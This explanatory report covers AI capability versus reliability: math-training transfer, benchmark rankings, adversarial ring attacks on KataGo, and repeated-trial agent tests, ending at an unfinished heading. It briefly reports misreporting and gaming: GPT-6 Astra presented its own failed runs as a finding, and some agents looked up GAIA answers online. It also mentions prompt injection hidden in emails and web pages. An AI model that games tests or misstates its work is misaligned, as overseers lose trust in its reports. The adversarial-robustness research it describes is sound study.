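To find out whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at anything else, researchers have to train a model on mathematics and test it on other tasks, because correlations cannot show this. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, after first testing more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four that need other kinds of reasoning, such as coding and medical questions, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. In some models, gains in mathematics had carried over to other tasks, while other models had become worse at them.

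The training method predicted the outcome better than the models' size or design did. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. To compare the methods directly, the researchers trained separate copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. The supervised copy in the table imitated solutions by a larger model that reasoned at length.

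| Average accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 45 | 21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54 | 51 | 53 |

The four scores that Huan and colleagues list average 51, although their paper prints 60. The copy trained with supervised fine-tuning and the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved by similar amounts in mathematics. On non-reasoning tasks, supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it.

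Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

The copy trained by reinforcement learning had an average relative gain of 176% in mathematics and 52% on the tasks that need little reasoning, for an index of 29. The supervised copy gained 157% in mathematics but lost 65% on the other tasks, for an index of −41. The sign of the index is more trustworthy than its size, because low starting scores inflate relative gains. One benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 10% to 28%, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the 52% gain. But reinforcement learning raised the scores on all four benchmarks that need little reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning lowered them all.

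The researchers attribute this to supervised fine-tuning changing far more of a model's behaviour than mathematics requires. They asked both copies to write an email resigning from a job. The original model would have ranked 14 words or word fragments differently in the reinforcement-learning copy's response, compared with 158 in the supervised copy's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working for a mathematics problem but not in a resignation.

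Even when skill transfers to a high-stakes domain, the gain can be small. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, from 13% to 56%. On HeadQA, a benchmark of health-care exam questions, it raised accuracy only from 37.6% to 40.2%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 34.8%. The controlled comparison used one fairly small model, and the leading developers train on many subjects at once, so these figures cannot be used to predict how much training in mathematics helps a 2026 model with medicine. But they show that equal gains in mathematics can come with opposite changes in other domains, and a buyer cannot tell from a mathematics score which training method the developer used.

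### Good rankings, bad error rates

Even if the best model at mathematics were always the best at everything else, it might still not be good enough at those other tasks. In this made-up example, five models solve mathematics problems and then calculate drug doses at two hospitals.

| Model | Mathematics problems solved | Wrong doses, hospital 1 | Wrong doses, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4% | 0.04% |
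| B | 88% | 6% | 0.06% |
| C | 74% | 9% | 0.09% |
| D | 60% | 15% | 0.15% |
| E | 41% | 22% | 0.22% |

The rank correlation between skill in mathematics and accuracy with doses is 1 at both hospitals. If each hospital can tolerate one wrong dose in a thousand, models A, B and C are acceptable at hospital 2, but no model is acceptable at hospital 1, where even model A gets one dose in 25 wrong. The correlation depends only on the order of the models, so multiplying every error rate by a hundred leaves it unchanged. The correlation can help a hospital decide which model to test, but the hospital still has to measure the error rate.

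Something similar happened on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these human judges with an AI agent. The team calibrated the automated judge on four older models, which human judges had given a combined success rate of 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It therefore overstated success by a factor of two to three, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so anyone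 who checked only the ranking would have missed the error.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. It had to design a bathroom and used an image generator to produce a convincing picture of it, but the actual three-dimensional model was crude and untextured. A judge could discover this only by inspecting the file in design software, which is the kind of computer work that AI agents still do badly.

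### Index scores and real work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. Despite their near tie on the index, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

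These percentages are shares of requirements met, not of tasks completed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round of the test, explains that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. With an 82% chance on each, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and with a 65% chance, about 1%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can meet most requirements and still rarely complete a task. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports such a result for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. On a set of long office projects, it met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the projects.

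Some of the errors would be hard for a busy reader to notice. In the earlier round at Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks errors in general are becoming harder to notice (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He calls the model often expert and says its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. Models still fail some easy questions, but if Mollick is right, users will find it harder to guess where the newest models will fail.

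Epoch AI's test has limits as evidence against the index. The October round had 11 tasks, all from one employer (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and a different selection might have narrowed or widened the gap between the two leaders. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test difficult but makes the average a poor estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do.

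AI agents' performance on real work, as measured by the Remote Labor Index, has improved along with their benchmark scores. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The latter two had tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October, so their tie on benchmarks did predict a tie on paid work.

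This is serious evidence for general capability, since few of these freelance projects resemble a benchmark question. But the index score did not show the level of success, and Fable 5.2's work still fell below the professional standard on nearly six projects in ten. Choosing only short jobs would not have avoided the failures, because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time a person needed for a project rose. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Gans's model allows for this, because a better system in the model can be just as uneven as a worse one.

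### Proofs that a computer has checked

The mathematical results of 2026 seem to be the most impressive evidence that AI can be trusted with hard problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

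A proof that passes the checker is correct, however many faulty attempts came before it, because the checker would have rejected a faulty proof. Suppose a system produces a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The checker discards the failures and the mathematicians publish the success. Mathematicians using a system that was right in half of its attempts would also publish only valid proofs, so nobody can tell from a published proof how often either system is right when no one checks. Such proofs are strong evidence of capability but weak evidence about the reliability of unchecked answers.

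Even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, experts still have to check that the statement expresses the question people wanted to answer. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

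Most high-stakes decisions have no comparable filter. A doctor cannot try 500 treatments on a patient and keep the one that works, and may not learn for months whether the chosen treatment was right. Partial checks exist, such as a blood test for Lyme disease or a pharmacist's review of a prescription, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to make up for an unreliable system. In 10,000 attempts, the system that is right 1% of the time would give 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. Lean would accept the 100 and reject the rest. A human reviewer who recognised every right answer and caught 99% of the wrong ones would still let 99 wrong answers through, so about half of the answers that passed review would be wrong.

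## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A system's skill can also be uneven within a single task, even one at which it beats every human player. The best-studied example is the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later programs are even stronger. Yet researchers have found a strategy simple enough for an amateur to learn that regularly beat several of those later programs.

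### How Go programs choose moves

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of connected enemy stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

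Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for a program to check. David Wu, who developed the open-source program KataGo, describes the usual solution in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Given a position, a neural network suggests likely moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the suggestions, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions and revises the estimate. The program trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to predict the better moves that the program finds by searching.

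At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

*V* + α × *p* × √(*N* − 1)/(1 + *n*)

where *V* is the average estimated result after that move, *p* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is the number of positions examined so far, *n* is the number examined after that move, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that the search has neglected, but only in proportion to *p*. If α is 1, two moves look equally good, and the network gives one of them nearly all the probability and the other one chance in 10,000, the search examines about 10,000 positions before it first tries the unlikely move. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but only where it looks.

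AlphaGo, which had the same basic design, beat Lee four games to one. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70% at move 79 and dropped only around move 87. Lee had found a position that AlphaGo misjudged, but one game wasn't enough to tell whether anyone could do it again.

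### A program trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for repeatable weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

The researchers trained an opposing program, the adversary, in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its internal settings. Because the adversary began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, they started it against early versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it to later versions and then gave KataGo more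 search.

The first adversary trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers had switched off KataGo's human-like settings and used the scoring rules it had trained under. This is evidence against some observers' suspicion that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing to remove doomed stones before counting. When the researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

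So they trained a second adversary against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training budget. It found a different weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

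The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, over 2,000 times as many. A search that large takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games played at that level, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

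The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its training rewarded only beating KataGo, so it plays moves that work only if the opponent makes KataGo's particular mistake. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single rating can describe this cycle, because a rating puts all players in one order.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

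The second adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary gradually encloses from outside. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. When the ring runs out of liberties, the adversary captures all of it, and the loss is usually too large to recover from.

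KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo is therefore very badly calibrated in these positions, and anyone relying on its estimate would get no warning.

Wu thinks the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail on rings. For example, an eye usually doesn't count if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that wouldn't count under this rule. Such shapes are rare in KataGo's games against itself, so the network had little chance to learn the exception. This is a small case of distribution shift caused by the opponent. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal activity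 was similar up to its 25th layer and then diverged in a few places in the 26th, which shows where the error arises but doesn't fully explain it.

The adversary did much worse against programs it had never played. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it chose moves as if they would reply like KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, adapted the strategy more successfully than the adversary did. After studying its games, he played without a computer's help and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero, and he beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used rings to beat several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

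### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a strengthened KataGo network released in May 2023, and it won 47% of 400 games when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

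Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The second was a different type of network. KataGo's network at the time worked mainly on small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The team therefore built a new program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program reached roughly the level of the best human players when it examined 32,768 positions per move, and won two of three games against professionals.

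| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attackers in the table used some form of ring. The variations look minor to a human player, and none is much harder to defend against than the others, but training on one gave the programs limited protection against the next. Another attacker used a quite different method, setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then could not legally recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against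 deeper search.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The 56% against the May 2024 version came from a different attacker, so the two figures do not show that KataGo got worse. The separately trained attacker in the arms race won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move. A tester who tried only that attacker might have concluded that the program was nearly safe, but the final attacker beat the same program in 42% of games even when the program examined sixteen times as many positions.

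Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack took little computing. In their arms race between attack and defense, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defensive training. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never face a strategy that it evaluates incorrectly.

### KataGo since 2024

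In his undated interview with Go Magic, Wu said that the added examples now let KataGo correctly evaluate the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the basic problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the number and kind of their eyes, and in how many other groups are fighting around them, so there are too many combinations for anyone to supply examples of each.

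*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining the older design with a transformer reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from about 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, those games came from an old adversary, and one trained against the new network might find a new attack.

KataGo switched to transformers in 2026. According to the project's update log, they were officially released in July, were introduced into self-play in August, and are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. KataGo's ratings come only from games between its own networks, so they are a poor guide to how the new networks would do against an outside opponent looking for weaknesses. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks. The earlier vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that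 the change of design has fixed the problem, but that program was weaker and had much less training.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start and more time. He had these advantages because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* still presented the win as a surprising sign of what people can do. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his comeback to avoiding fights and quietly securing territory. Shin needed two extra stones to win by good play, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had been able to give away nine and win with the ring trick.

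### Average case and worst case

A system's average-case performance is how well it does across the cases it normally meets, weighted by how common they are. Its worst-case performance is how well it does on the case it handles worst. KataGo's average-case performance against people is superhuman, but Wang and colleagues proved that its worst-case performance was terrible. One repeatable winning plan was enough to prove this. Beating a few attackers doesn't prove that a system's worst-case performance is good, because a better attacker may exist.

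The 97.3% is not KataGo's failure rate in ordinary play. The share of games that KataGo loses because of rings equals

share of games with a dangerous ring × share of those games that KataGo loses

If a dangerous ring came up in one ordinary game in 100,000, and KataGo lost every such game, it would lose 0.001% of its games because of rings. The adversary deliberately builds a ring in almost every game. Nobody has measured how often dangerous rings occur in games between ordinary players. They are probably very rare, since professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. The weakness is unlikely to matter to a user who wants KataGo to review a friendly game.

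### Do people have the same problem?

People also have blind spots, which magicians and confidence tricksters exploit, and Wu notes that looped groups confuse human Go players at first. The adversary in the experiments had the advantage of playing as many games as it liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from losing. If researchers could play Lee Sedol a million times without him learning from the games, they might well find an otherwise bad plan that beats him. Neither study can rule this out, so neither proves that people would hold up better under an equally thorough search.

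But that advantage also exists outside the laboratory. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in private, and a plan that beats one copy will beat every copy with the same network and settings. A human champion who loses to a strange plan can think about it overnight, and Wu says people usually grasp the idea of the ring after a few examples. KataGo needed new training, and even then it lost to variations a human would have handled easily. Companies that sell AI systems can reduce this disadvantage by updating them often and watching for repeated attacks, but then a system's safety depends on how quickly the company notices an attack.

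It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and other training methods, such as playing against a varied population of opponents, might produce more robust ones. Tseng and colleagues consider Go an easy case for defenders, because the rules allow few moves and the programs are far better than people. Both may be right, since self-play may leave gaps that a system trained on human examples would not have, while a system that reads free text gives an attacker far more options than a Go board does. The studies don't predict how often a medical or legal system could be fooled, but they show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee protection.

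### Uses with an opponent

Worst-case performance matters most where someone gains from causing a failure. Criminals test stolen cards against a bank's fraud detector, and malware writers can check their programs against a virus scanner before releasing them. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading, where a rival could profit by causing a program to make bad trades. Attackers also hide instructions in the emails and web pages that AI agents read, and *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against this with an attacker that adapts to each defence.

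Unlike a Go program, a diagnostic system that reads scans has no opponent searching for its weaknesses, so its failure rate on a representative sample of patients is more useful than its failure rate against an adversary. An insurer's system may face an opponent, though, because a clinic that is paid by diagnosis could reword its records until the system approves a higher fee. Driving is mostly like reading scans, since pedestrians don't try to cause crashes and roadworks aren't designed to, but cars cover so many miles that they meet rare situations without anyone looking for them.

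A measured failure rate can also go out of date quickly when there is an opponent. A fraud detector that misses one in a thousand fraudulent payments this month may miss far more next month, even if the software and the honest customers haven't changed, because the criminals whose payments got through will repeat what worked.

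## Repeated trials: getting the same task right every time

KataGo loses to ring attacks because an opponent looks for its weakness, but language models can fail without an opponent. A model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, because it generates its words partly at random. A benchmark that tests each question only once can't distinguish a model that always answers correctly from one that happened to do so that time.

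### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Researchers use two scores for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

| Success rate on one attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
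|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 96.1% |
| 99.9% | over 99.999% | 99.6% |

A system that succeeds nine times in ten gets an almost perfect pass@k score but a mediocre pass^k score. Pass@k suits a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one valid proof and can discard the failures. An airline whose AI agent handles refunds needs pass^k, because four customers with the same request should all get the right amount.

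The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard for the system. Real systems often violate both assumptions, and comparing the two scores shows how. The two agents from the start of this report both succeed 60% of the time. The agent that always solves the same 60% of its tasks scores 60% on both pass@4 and pass^4. The agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 97.4% on pass@4 and 13.0% on pass^4. A wide gap between the scores therefore means that the system succeeds at many tasks only some of the time.

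Testers often run more than *k* attempts and calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts in which every answer is correct. For example, a model might answer a question correctly in five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of those six attempts, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model's pass^4 on that question is 5/15, or one third.

### Humanity's First Exam

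Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this second score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three close variations. The models answered without web search or other tools.

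The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They also scored 100% on "family pass@4", the lenient score, so they were capable of solving every family. They averaged 85.8% on "family pass^4", the strict score, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

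Under "family pass^4", a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) relays a report that not even the leading models manage 16 right answers in a row.

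Whether the family score covers four answers or 16 affects how to interpret the result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on one attempt. If the family score covered four answers, independent errors would give 0.978^4, or 91.5%. That is close to Astra's actual 92.4%, so its errors would seem to be random. With 16 answers, independent errors would give 0.978^16, or 70%. The other leading models show the same pattern. For single-attempt scores of 96% to 98%, independent errors over 16 answers would give family scores of 52% to 72%, well below the 80.5% to 92.4% that the five models achieved.

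So the models' errors cluster. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong and failed 7.6% of the families, or about ten. If all its wrong answers came from those ten, it was wrong about 29% of the time there and never wrong elsewhere. Users would have trouble keeping those questions away from the model, because to a person they look as easy as the rest. Clustering also means that once a tester has asked a question several times, a new question usually reveals more than repeating the old one.

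Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, although Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) included images. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. A company should expect fewer failures of this kind than the overall score suggests if it uses a model only to read text, and more if it uses the model to read photographs.

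The exam is another case in which a model's rank on one test did not predict its rank on the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got every answer right in 73.7% of families, 19 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had beaten on Epoch AI's own work. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although with only 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of four or five points.

### Why the exam's scores are not everyday error rates

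DeepMind chose the questions because models fail them. Each seed prompt had to produce at least one wrong answer when five models from the first half of 2026 tried it four times each. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would be shocking. The exam therefore excludes questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which probably include most of the easy questions people ask.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. If only 2% of everyday questions would pass the filter, and models almost never missed the rest, a model that got 2.2% of the exam's answers wrong would get about 0.04% of everyday questions wrong, or one in 2,300. Nobody knows the real proportion, so exam results can't be converted into an everyday failure rate, but they can show that the best models still fail some easy questions some of the time.

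The choice of models for the panel may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam will contain more questions that Gemini and Claude tend to get wrong than ones GPT does. This might explain part of OpenAI's lead, though the published comparisons don't test it. The filter could also miss a weakness that only newer models have.

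Faisal reports that four human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. The exam favoured people in one respect, because DeepMind kept a seed prompt only if at least three of the four raters got it right. We can't tell from a single attempt whether the raters would fail the same questions again, as the models tend to, or make scattered mistakes that a second look would fix.

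### Testing agents five times over

Each question on DeepMind's exam requires a single answer, but AI agents work in several steps, so they have more ways to vary between attempts. Rabanser and colleagues, whose definition of reliability appeared at the start of this report, tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

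Each agent did every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with artificial faults in the agents' tools, and with changes to the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, so an agent in ordinary use may be less consistent than these tests suggest. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers.

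To score whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, Rabanser and colleagues use

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has *p* = 0.8, which gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

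The score drops steeply after a single disagreement, and an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always solves it. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online table of results, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, almost as high as the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which solved 80%. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes, but it mixes capability with consistency, which the researchers wanted to measure separately.

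The first version of the study gave even lower scores because of an error in its formula. Any task on which the five runs disagreed scored zero, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Four readers noticed the error, and the team corrected it. The team also found that some agents had looked up GAIA's answers online, and blocked access to them for the final version.

### What improved and what did not

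Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. To measure it, the researchers group tasks by the agent's confidence and calculate the difference between average confidence and the success rate in each group. They then subtract the weighted average of those differences from 1. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and succeeds at 60% of them scores 0.8. In Princeton's table, the least accurate agent scores 0.36, so its confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average. The agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.93.

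Agents also became better at following rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. The least accurate agent in the table completed 67% of tasks without a violation, and the most accurate completed 99%. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken a rule, so these figures depend partly on that model's reliability.

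An agent can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, for example by stating its average success rate as its confidence on every task. The ability to tell them apart improved much less than calibration did. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by taking pairs of one success and one failure and finding the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on Princeton's table scores 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for choosing which of its answers to check. Newer models got better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones got worse.

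The researchers report that outcome consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models can attempt a task in more ways, so their behavior has more room to vary. Agents usually took the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". The changing order makes an agent's actions harder for a bank or an airline to audit, even when the outcome is right.

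Rewording a request still affected many agents. The researchers give the example of a system that understands "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". In Princeton's table, the agent with the best overall reliability kept 84% of its usual success rate when instructions were reworded, but its success rate did not fall when its tools returned errors. Agents generally handled tool errors better than rewording, which may be surprising because they learned from human language.

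### How much weight the agent study can bear

Rabanser and colleagues conclude from these results that two years of fast progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. A different scaffold might make the same model more consistent by retrying failed steps or checking results before finishing.

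The overall reliability score also depends on a debatable choice to weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally. Robustness means holding up when wording, tools or data formats change. The researchers report harm and rule violations separately, so that readers can see rare disasters even when the average is good. All 15 agents in Princeton's table score between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Predictability, which combines calibration with telling successes from failures, ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. Giving it more weight would show faster progress. That would be defensible, since a hospital that plans to hand doubtful cases to a doctor cares most about predictability.

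A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable once they are capable enough. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency must be at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at an 80% success rate and 0.96 at 99%. The leaderboard also gives the objection some support. The four most accurate agents score 0.81 to 0.87 for outcome consistency, and the other 11 score 0.55 to 0.80.

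Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an article about the study for general readers, accept that greater accuracy could eventually resolve the issue. They think unsupervised high-stakes work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. For this reason they reject a more hopeful forecast, in which reliability keeps rising in a straight line and reaches 100% in about three years.

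That expectation is a judgement, and many cautious forecasts have underestimated AI progress. The objection is right about where the trend ends, but buyers today have to choose among models that haven't reached that point. GPT-6.2 Astra is extremely capable and got 97.8% of DeepMind's easy prompts right, yet it failed to get every answer right in one family out of 13.

### A warning from 2024

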